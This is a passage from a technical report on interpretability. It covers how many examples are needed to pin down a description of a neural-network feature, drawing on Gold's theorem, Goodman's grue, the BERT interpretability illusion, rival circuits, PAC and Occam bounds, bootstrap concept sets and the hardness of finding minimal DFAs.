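Two programs that give the same output on every possible input compute the same function. No experiment could support one over the other, so a researcher can keep whichever is easier to read. But it can be hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent. An algorithm can check whether two regexes match the same strings, but no algorithm can check equivalence for every pair of Python programs. Whether two English labels are equivalent also depends on the evaluator interpreting them.

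The length limit in the table only affects words of 100 or more characters, which people don't write. Collecting more web text won't show whether the feature ignores them, but a researcher can make up such a word and run it through the network. Whether that is worth doing depends on what the description is for. The limit makes no difference to predictions about ordinary prose, but limits of this kind could matter a lot if an attacker might design strange inputs to activate the feature or avoid activating it.

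R1 and R2 make different predictions for *CAN'T*, which does occur in ordinary text, so a large enough random sample will distinguish them. But a spelling that occurs once in a billion tokens will probably be missing from the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues recorded, and researchers who have only those tokens can't learn how the feature responds to it.

### Gold's theorem

A random sample separates R1 from R2 only if it includes texts on which the feature does not fire. If the feature follows R1 and the sample contains only activating texts, every example is another instance of *can't*, which all six rules match. E. Mark Gold studied this kind of problem in 1967, partly to understand how children learn a language from hearing correct sentences.

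In Gold's model, the learner has to identify a target set of strings from a known class of sets. Each set consists of the strings that one program matches, so the class corresponds to a description language. The learner receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string in the target eventually appears. After each string, it guesses a set. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the target, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds on every set in it, whatever the order of the strings.

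Gold proved that a class is not identifiable from positive examples if it contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. The proof, which Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, is a recipe for fooling any learner. Take these sets:

$$S_1 = \{a\}, \quad S_2 = \{a, aa\}, \quad S_3 = \{a, aa, aaa\}, \ \ldots, \quad S_\infty = \{a, aa, aaa, \ldots\}$$

Suppose we give the learner *a* repeatedly until it settles on $S_1$, then add *aa* and repeat the strings of $S_2$ until it settles on $S_2$, and so on. If at some stage it never settles on $S_n$, it has failed to identify $S_n$ from a legitimate sequence of its strings. If it settles at every stage, the whole sequence contains every string in $S_\infty$, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and so has failed to identify $S_\infty$.

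The theorem applies to regexes, because a list of alternatives can match any finite set and a pattern with an asterisk can match an infinite one. Preferring short regexes doesn't help. Johnson stresses that the proof covers every possible learner, including those that prefer simple hypotheses and those that take a string's failure to appear for a long time as a sign that it doesn't belong.

Explicit negative examples solve the problem. A learner given labelled positive and negative strings can go through a fixed list of candidates and always guess the first one that fits every string so far. Every wrong candidate ahead of the target will eventually conflict with some string, so the learner reaches the target and stays there.

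### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes are identifiable from positive examples alone. Every set $S$ in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite collection $T$ of its strings such that no set $S'$ in the class satisfies

$$T \subseteq S' \subsetneq S$$

There must also be an algorithm that lists the tell-tale for each set. Once the learner has seen all of $T$, the target cannot be a smaller set inside $S$, so the learner can guess $S$. If the target contains any strings outside $S$, the learner will eventually see one. In Gold's class, an infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of its strings is a smaller set in the class.

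Each of the six rules has a tell-tale of one word:

| Rule | Tell-tale |
|---|---|
| R1: exactly "can't" | can't |
| R2: "can't" in any case | CAN'T |
| R3: starts with lower-case "can" | can |
| R4: ends in lower-case "n't" | won't |
| R5: any negated verb | cannot |
| R6: any word | table |

A learner that always guesses one of the narrowest consistent rules will therefore eventually guess the right one. If that rule is R1, the learner will be right from the first word, but it can never confirm this from activating words, because all six rules will remain in the version space.

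The details of a description language can determine whether its programs are identifiable. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, describe Angluin's results on regexes built from letters and repeated parts, with no alternatives. If repetition means "one or more times", positive examples are enough to identify the set. Every letter in the pattern must appear in the string, so only finitely many of these sets can contain any given string. If repetition means "zero or more times", repeated parts can match nothing, so a very long pattern can match a short string. This class is not identifiable from positive examples when the alphabet has two or more letters.

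### Explainers and top activations

Gold's conditions are stricter than an explainer's in some respects. The learner must succeed on every order of the strings, however contrived, and must find exactly the right set. Johnson argues that the theorem therefore reveals little about children, who hear normal speech and need only learn something close enough to their parents' language. An explainer doesn't need a perfect description either. If its labels are limited to 200 characters, there are finitely many of them, so with a fixed evaluator they define a finite class, and every finite class is identifiable.

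Most explainers also get some negative evidence from the tokens around an activating token. But these neighbours are rarely near misses, so they mainly rule out the broadest descriptions.

In other respects, Gold's learner has an easier task. It can see an unlimited number of examples, whereas an explainer typically sees between 5 and 40 texts. Johnson shows that under any fixed limit on the number of examples, no learner is guaranteed to identify the right set, even when there are only two candidates, if the two overlap, because every example might come from the overlap. R1 and R2 have this problem, since *can't* fits both.

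Gold's learner also eventually sees every string in the target language. An explainer shown only the strongest activations will never see the weak ones, even with unlimited texts, so it is in effect learning about a feature with a higher threshold. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, it would see almost only Arabic text.

Randomly sampled activations would give stronger evidence about a feature's rule than top activations do. Suppose a feature follows R4 and fires only on *can't*, *won't* and *don't*, which are equally common. The chance that ten random activating words are all *can't* is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000, so ten in a row would be strong evidence for a narrower rule. If the ten words were the top activations, they would be much weaker evidence, because the feature may fire on all three words but most strongly on *can't*.

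### Simplicity and the description language

When several programs fit the examples, it is common to choose the simplest, as AlphaRegex and Popper do. But a program may be short in one description language and long in another.

Suppose the feature fires on *can't*, *won't* and *don't* but not on *table*. Only R4 and R5 fit. As an ordinary regex, R4 is `.*n't`, while R5 has to list every negated verb. As a semantic regex, R5 is the single field `[:field negated verb:]`. Semantic regexes have no built-in unit for the ending of a word, so R4 needs a list of symbols or a field with a longer name. Choosing the shortest description therefore favours R4 with ordinary regexes and R5 with semantic regexes, and the two rules make opposite predictions about *CAN'T* and *cannot*.

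The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones not examined by then are blue. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green", but only because its definition uses "green" and "blue". In a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise), "green" would be defined as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

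A feature can pose the same puzzle. Say that a token is a "numonth" if it is a number within the first 32 tokens of a text or the name of a month after that. If every excerpt in the probing dataset is 32 tokens long, "fires on numbers" and "fires on numonths" fit equally well. The first description is shorter in a language with the predicates `number` and `month`, while the second would be shorter in a language with `numonth` and its opposite. Nobody would choose the second pair of predicates, but the examples provide no evidence against it.

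Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions. A language model does something similar when it proposes "numbers", because it learned from human writing. This is usually sensible, but networks may use categories that people have no word for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that interpreters may project human concepts onto such categories.

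In theory, the choice of language matters less as the data grows. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same function differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. This bound helps little with feature descriptions, because they are far shorter than any translator.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

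Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily the choice of examples can produce a misleading description of a neuron. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking out an object such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

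Any of these patterns would have made a convincing label on its own. To find out how common the problem was, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets, two of them from Wikipedia. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
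|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, looked just as meaningful as single neurons. Across the four datasets, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this:

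- Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from, with high accuracy.
- BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. The top ten for a neuron often lie close together and share a topic, even if the neuron doesn't track that topic anywhere else.
- People see patterns that may not be there. One annotator averaged 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

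More questions from Quora would not have corrected the label about songs. Natural text left the description open, as it did for R1 and R2, but the missing examples were in other datasets. The team recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing top-ten lists without a common activation threshold. For a given neuron and pair of datasets, the activation ranges of the two lists overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every sentence on one list activated the neuron more strongly than every sentence on the other. A threshold between the two ranges would have classed the weaker list as non-activating, so its pattern would no longer have been a candidate description of when the neuron fires.

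The researchers also found some meanings that held across datasets. They divided the sentences into five bands of activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of combinations, still far more than expected by chance.

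The experiment was small and used whole-sentence representations from an old model, so its percentages don't carry over to SAE features. Later studies didn't repeat it but found related problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that explanations of image models depended heavily on the dataset used to infer the concepts. It also cites Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained features that looked interpretable.

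### Rival circuits

Since 2025, much of the debate about whether networks have unique explanations has been about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logic gates such as AND and OR, or 45,543 in total.

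They also tried starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match steps to neurons so that changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons in the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not generally to one.

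These counts don't transfer to feature descriptions. All 45,543 interpretations describe the same function, XOR, and they conflict only because each makes a different claim about the steps inside the network. Two programs that describe a feature and give the same output on every input don't conflict, because neither makes any claim about how the network computes the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

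*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the two problems to different causes. For predictive methods, which include feature descriptions, the cause is underspecification, meaning that many models fit the same data. For circuits, it is overdetermination, meaning that several parts of a network are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

The paper's smallest example of overdetermination has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes that copy it, and an output:

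$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ OR } B$$

The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the output. A preference for small circuits rules out $\{A, B\}$, but $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are symmetric, so no measure of simplicity that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. Interventions can distinguish the circuits. If a researcher forces $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1 for both inputs, but $\{B\}$ still predicts 0 when $X = 0$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only the full circuit $\{A, B\}$.

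Features are easier in this respect because a researcher can measure a feature's activation on any input. If two programs disagree on an input, running the network on it will show which one is wrong there, though finding such an input is the difficult part.

### Whether a description has to be unique

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also cite a dispute about a method that finds combinations of neurons and changes their values to control a model. Makelov and colleagues argued that such changes can create an illusion of understanding by activating pathways the model doesn't normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion"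 Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply was that the method still predicts and controls the model's behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same test but fail in use. They cite classifiers that were built on SAE features and stopped working when the data changed. They also grant that different tasks need different degrees of uniqueness. Editing a single fact in a model requires isolating individual elements, while steering a model may only require finding the right group of them.

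Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a realist position and argue that every network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They reason that a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal representations didn't correspond to anything in the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even if one true explanation exists, the available evidence may not be enough to single it out.

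For feature descriptions, the pragmatic reply seems right when programs agree on every input a user will meet, but it doesn't justify choosing between programs that disagree on those inputs. "Asks about the meaning of a song" may be a useful label for neuron 221 on Quora text but would be useless on novels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of an arbitrary one. Most version spaces for features are too large to list, but a label can still include the main differences between the explanations. For the examples *can't*, *won't*, *don't* and *table*, a careful label would be "words ending in *n't*, or possibly all negated verbs; not tested on capitals or on *cannot*".

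## How many examples are enough

The careful label for the *n't* words doesn't specify what the feature does on capitals. How much that matters depends on how often capitals appear. If *CAN'T* is one input in a million, a wrong guess about it causes one error in a million predictions. Statistical learning theory uses this idea to calculate how many random examples are needed for a reliable description. Its standard is weaker than Gold's learning in the limit, because the learner may settle on an incorrect program as long as it rarely makes errors.

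### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, called a class of programs learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly correct program in a reasonable time, whatever the distribution of the examples. This became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs on which the program may be wrong, and "probably" refers to $\delta$, the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a program that is wrong more often than that.

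Valiant's learner received random positive examples and could also ask whether an input of its own choosing was positive. The usual textbook version has only random inputs with their correct labels. For a finite description language $L$, the proof that Kearns and Vazirani give in their chapter *Occam's Razor* takes a few lines. Suppose the feature follows some program in $L$, and call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad program gets one random input right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ independent inputs with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|L|$ bad programs, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is less than

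$$|L|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |L|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|L| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the six rules, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $(1.79 + 3.00)/0.1 = 47.9$, which rounds up to 48 examples. After 48 random words, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule left in the version space is right on at least 90% of words from the same source.

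Whether this identifies the true rule depends on how often the source produces each word. If the seven words are equally common, any wrong rule errs on at least one input in seven, which is more than 10%, so only the true rule is likely to fit all the examples. If *CAN'T* makes up one input in a thousand, 48 examples will not include it 95% of the time. R1 (exactly "can't") and R2 ("can't" in any case) then both fit the examples, and both are right on nearly every input.

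### The Occam bound

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of programs in the language, so relatively few are enough even for a very large language. The table uses the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before.

| Description language | Programs | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| The six rules | 6 | 48 |
| Date rules with 3 one-place predicates | 29 | 64 |
| Date rules with 30 one-place predicates | 6,356 | 118 |
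| Programs of at most 100 bits | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | 731 |
| Labels of at most 200 characters | $4 \times 10^{395}$ | 9,138 |

The fourth row is an example of an Occam bound. There are fewer than $2^{b+1}$ programs of at most $b$ bits, so

$$m \ge \frac{(b+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough. The last row assumes 95 possible characters and a fixed evaluator that turns each label into a program.

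A 100-bit program that reproduces 731 yes-or-no labels has compressed them to about a seventh of their length, which is unlikely to happen by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved in *Occam's razor* that any fast method for finding a nearly minimal consistent program is also a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense. This guarantee allows the program to grow with the data, provided it grows more slowly than the number of examples. It doesn't cover a regex that lists the positive strings, like $b \mid ab \mid aab$, because the list grows as fast as the data.

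The name "Occam" is slightly misleading, because the proof depends only on the number of programs. The same bound would hold for any other list of $2^{101}$ programs fixed before seeing the data, including one in which "grue" has a short description and "green" a long one. This doesn't contradict Goodman, because the guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. If every excerpt is 32 tokens long, "fires on numonths" will predict well on further 32-token excerpts, but the guarantee doesn't cover longer texts, because they are a different source.

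Some languages are infinite, such as the agricultural rules of Dalal and colleagues, which place a texture measurement between two limits that can in principle be any numbers. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives a bound for such cases that replaces $\ln|L|$ with a term based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the language can label in every possible way. The dimension is two for a single interval, because an interval can include either, both or neither of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

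### Features that rarely fire

When a feature fires rarely, a guarantee of 90% or even 99% accuracy doesn't rule out a program that misses every firing. If the feature fires on one input in 1,000, a program that always predicts "does not fire" is 99.9% accurate. An error of 10% might be tolerable for a feature that fires on half of all inputs.

A useful guarantee needs an error well below the firing rate. If the error is at most a tenth of the firing rate, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the program finds at least 90% of the firings and at least 90% of its predicted firings are real. By the 100-bit bound, that takes

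$$\frac{70.0 + 3.0}{0.0001} \approx 730{,}000$$

random inputs, of which only about 730 activate the feature.

The bound is a worst case, and fewer inputs are often enough. But even if only two programs are left, and they disagree on one input in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement.

At a fixed ratio of error to firing rate, the number of examples required is inversely proportional to the firing rate. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues recorded would satisfy the 100-bit bound for features that fire on at least one token in about 14,000. This calculation overstates the dataset's effective size, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. If each 32-token excerpt counted as a single draw, the dataset would contain only about 312,500 draws.

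### Sampling activating and non-activating inputs separately

The obvious remedy is to draw activating and non-activating inputs separately. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) defines learning this way. The learner can request a random positive example or a random negative one, and its error must be below $\varepsilon$ on each kind. For 100-bit programs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a total failure probability of 5%, about 740 examples of each kind are enough. "Never fires" now fails immediately because it is wrong on every activating input.

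Separate sampling therefore fixes the problem for recall but not for precision. If one input in 1,000 is activating, even a small error rate on the other 999 produces many false alarms. The next table assumes a program with 90% recall.

| False alarms among non-activating inputs | Precision in a balanced sample | Precision on natural text | Random non-activating examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
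| 10% | 90% | 0.9% | 740 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 8.3% | 7,400 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 47% | 74,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 90% | 740,000 |

The last row needs about as many random inputs as before. Separate sampling also doesn't greatly reduce how many inputs the network has to process, since finding 740 activating inputs at this firing rate means trying about 740,000. It does reduce how much an explainer or evaluator has to read. The network can label each input with little compute, but an explainer or evaluator has to read every text it receives, so it helps to send only a few. A few non-activating texts can replace hundreds of thousands only if they are near misses instead of random ones.

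Sampling activating texts poses its own problem when a neuron is polysemantic, because the sample may miss some of the kinds of text that activate it. Valiant illustrates this with an urn containing marbles of $S$ types, and asks how many someone must draw to be fairly sure that the unseen types make up only a small share of the urn. If a neuron responds to four kinds of text, like the one Bricken and colleagues describe, then 65 random activating texts give at least a 90% chance that the kinds seen account for 90% of its firings. Raising both figures to 99% takes about 1,000 texts, whereas most explainers are given between 5 and 40.

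### Neuron identification as learning in reverse

All the bounds so far assume that some program fits perfectly, which is rarely true for real features. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) drops this assumption. It describes neuron identification as roughly the reverse of machine learning, because the search is for a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. The same theory can therefore apply to both.

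Let $C$ be a finite set of concepts. Write $s(c)$ for the true similarity between concept $c$ and the neuron over all inputs, and $\hat{s}(c)$ for the similarity measured on a random probing dataset. The similarity can be accuracy, IoU or another score. Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin large enough that the measurement for any single concept is off by more than $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

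$$\max_{c \in C}\,|\hat{s}(c) - s(c)| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right).$$

The proof uses a union bound, like the PAC proof. Each concept is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/|C|$, so the chance that at least one measurement fails is at most $\delta$. If none fails, the concept with the highest measured score has a true score within $2r$ of the best in $C$, because at worst its measured score is too high by $r$ and the best concept's is too low by $r$.

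For the five scores that Yan and colleagues analyse in detail, the margin has the same form,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of inputs that effectively count towards the score. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$. The neuron fires on 150 inputs and the concept matches 150, with 100 in common, so their union contains 200.

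| Score | Inputs that count | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All inputs | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| IoU | Firings and matches combined | 200 | 0.16 |
| Recall | Firings | 150 | 0.19 |
| Precision | Inputs matching the concept | 150 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | $\rho(1-\rho)$ times all inputs | 148 | 0.19 |

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and $\rho$ is the share of inputs that match the concept. The paper's table defines the quantities under the square root as fractions of the dataset, but the formulas for IoU, precision and recall work only with counts. The table also treats the neuron as the predictor and the concept as the truth, so its precision is what this report calls recall, and vice versa.

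Accuracy has by far the smallest margin, but for this neuron the guarantee is useless. The neuron fires on 1.5% of inputs, so "never fires" is 98.5% accurate, and a margin of 2.3 percentage points can't separate it from a perfect description. The IoU margin is wide, which reflects how little evidence there is. A measured IoU of 0.50 could be anything from 0.34 to 0.66, and shrinking the margin to 0.023 would take about 500,000 inputs at the same firing rate. A margin of 0.16 would be larger than the mean IoU of Mu and Andreas's formulas, which was 0.099.

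Dropping the assumption of a perfect program also increases the number of examples needed for greater precision. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, compared with twice as many to halve the error under the PAC bound. For the six rules, estimating every rule's accuracy to within 0.1 takes about 274 examples instead of 48. The square-root formula overestimates the number needed when nearly all inputs are easy, because it doesn't account for how little the score varies between samples in that case.

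Yan and colleagues checked the theory by simulation. In one test, a simulated neuron fired on 5% of inputs and the concept applied to 0.1%. Scores that depend on the number of inputs matching the concept (AUROC and, in the terms used here, precision) were much less accurate than recall and IoU, as the formulas imply. In another test, with 1,000 candidate concepts for a neuron, the gap between the selected concept and the truly best one shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. These simulations draw inputs exactly as the theorem assumes, so they support the mathematics but can't show whether real probing datasets meet its conditions.

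The team also varied the number of real images used to label neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 100 to 50,000. The labels one neuron received at different numbers of images included "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

### Bootstrap concept sets

When labels are that unstable, it makes sense to report several. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates repeated sampling by drawing new datasets from the original. Each new dataset has as many inputs as the original, but some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. The team runs the identification method on 100 of these datasets and counts how often it picks each concept. The team then adds concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results.

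They applied the procedure to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions to match neurons with words. The table shows the average share of resamples that yielded the most frequent concept, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of resamples.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top concept | CLIP-Dissect: set size | Network Dissection: top concept | Network Dissection: set size |
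|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

A single run often gives a label that would change with another sample of the same images. Checking for this by resampling takes little extra compute, because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

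Theorem 4.1 of the paper is meant to guarantee that the set probably contains the right concept $c^*$. It assumes that $c^*$ is among the candidates and beats every other concept by some fixed amount. It also uses $p$, an upper bound on the chance that a single trial picks the wrong concept. The formula in the main text differs from the one in the appendix, and neither quite follows from the argument.

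Let $K$ be the number of trials and $k$ the number that named a concept in the set $S$. If $c^*$ isn't in $S$, all $k$ of those trials were wrong. When the trials are independent and $k$ is a threshold fixed in advance, the chance of this is at most the chance of $k$ or more errors in $K$ trials, so

$$\Pr(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}.$$

The main text stops the sum at $K-k-1$. That is still a valid lower bound when $k$ is at least half of $K$, but a weaker one. The appendix stops at the same point and also swaps $p$ with $1-p$. With $K = 100$, $k = 95$ and $p = 0.05$, the three versions give very different guarantees:

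| Version | Guaranteed probability that the set contains $c^*$ |
|---|---|
| Sum up to $k-1$ | almost 1 |
| Main text | 0.44 |
| Appendix | almost 0 |

The corrected figure is too optimistic. The limit $p$ comes from the theorem about fresh random datasets, but all 100 resamples come from one dataset, so their errors aren't independent. If that dataset is unrepresentative, most of the resamples will be too. Suppose one dataset in 20 is misleading enough that nearly every resample yields the same wrong concept. The set will then miss $c^*$ about 5% of the time, however many resamples there are. A resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs in the original, so its error rate may exceed $p$ even for a typical dataset.

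The sets are still useful for showing that a label depends on which inputs were sampled. They can't show the effect of inputs missing from the whole dataset, which was the problem with the Quora label for BERT's neuron 221.

### Top activations and open-ended labels

Most explainers receive the texts with the highest activations rather than a random sample, so a PAC guarantee would cover only other texts with very high activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that this range accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Texts that cause lower activations are often very different, and they can't be reliably predicted from the texts with the highest activations.

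The second assumption, a finite set of concepts, is easier to satisfy but doesn't help much. Labels of at most 200 characters form a finite set, but the PAC bound requires 9,138 random examples to guarantee an error below 10% for them. With 40 examples, it gives that guarantee only for a choice between two programs. An explainer that chooses among all English phrases gets no guarantee from its own examples.

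A language model doesn't treat all English phrases as equally plausible, and the theory can account for this. Instead of giving every program an equal share of $\delta$, we can give each one a share proportional to its prior probability. The term $\ln|L|$ then becomes $\ln(1/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chosen program's prior probability. This works only if the probabilities are fixed before anyone sees the examples. A label with a prior probability of one in a million would need 169 examples, which is still more than most explainers get.

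A simpler solution is to test the label on fresh data. Once the explainer has written a label, an evaluator can score it on inputs the explainer never saw, so the explainer's open-ended choice no longer matters. Paulo and colleagues used 200 held-out excerpts for detection. For that sample size and $\delta = 0.05$, the same square-root formula, with one concept instead of 1,000, gives a margin of about 0.10 for a single label's accuracy. Choosing the best of ten labels on the same excerpts raises the margin to 0.12. A small test can therefore establish that a label is roughly right on balanced data, even when the examples used to write it could not. For the reasons above, it can't establish precision on natural text for a rare feature.

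### Finding the program is a separate problem

A good program can be hard to find even with enough examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the program's length, while the time needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially. With 50 choices for each symbol, there are about $10^{34}$ possible programs of 20 symbols. The bound requires only 813 examples for them, but no computer could try them all. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes this tension between examples and computation, and uses a language model's proposals to avoid searching through every program.

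Computer scientists have studied the difficulty most closely for deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA reads a string one character at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. A DFA for $a^*b$ needs three states. It stays in the first while reading *a*'s, moves to the second, an accepting state, on *b*, and moves to a permanent rejecting state if anything follows. Every ordinary regex has an equivalent DFA.

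Finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of labelled strings is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew no faster than some power of the input's size would also give such methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. The standard reference is a 1978 paper by Gold, but Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) point out in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which attach outputs to moves instead of states and sometimes need fewer states. They found errors in two later adaptations of the proof and gave a correct one for DFAs that read a two-letter alphabet.

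Even a nearly smallest automaton is hard to find in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that if the smallest consistent DFA has $s$ states, then for every constant $k$, no fast algorithm can always find one with fewer than $s^k$ states unless P = NP. This holds even if the algorithm may return a regex instead. Chalermsook and colleagues (2014) strengthened the result in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, showing that no fast algorithm does much better in the worst case than storing the examples in a tree.

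More regular data sometimes makes the problem easy. Pitt and Warmuth cite a fast algorithm for the case where the examples include every string up to a given length, and Angluin's proof that the problem is hard if even a small fraction of those strings is missing. Activation records have a different kind of regularity. In a model that reads from left to right, recording a feature on every token of a text gives a label for every prefix of that text. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) studied the same arrangement in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, using a long binary string with a label for each prefix. Finding the smallest DFA is still NP-hard in this case.

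Their proof encodes a puzzle in the labels: colour the points of a network with $K$ colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A small enough DFA fits the labels exactly when such a colouring exists. Unless P = NP, the theorems therefore rule out a fast synthesizer that always finds the smallest pattern. A fast method may still work on most real features, and nothing suggests that those features resemble these puzzles.

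Short patterns avoid this difficulty because a computer can try them all. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, and the Occam bound for them is 176 examples. AlphaRegex solved its 25 textbook problems in seconds for much the same reason. A search for a longer program doesn't have to find the smallest one that fits the examples, because the bound covers any consistent program within the length limit.

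Changing the description language can also trade examples for computation. Suppose a polysemantic feature fires when facts $A$ and $B$ hold, or when $C$ and $D$ hold. Pitt and Valiant proved that finding rules of this form, with two alternatives, is hard in general. But the same rule can be written as

$$(A \lor C) \land (A \lor D) \land (B \lor C) \land (B \lor D),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Rules of this second form are easy to learn. The algorithm starts with every possible pair of facts joined by "or" and deletes each pair that some activating example violates. With 30 yes-or-no facts about each token, the PAC bound is about 690 examples for the first form and about 12,500 for the second, because the second language contains far more rules. The answer is also harder to read, so a researcher who wants "a number after a month, or a capitalised word at the start"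 still has to recover it from a long list of conditions.

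## Choosing informative counterexamples

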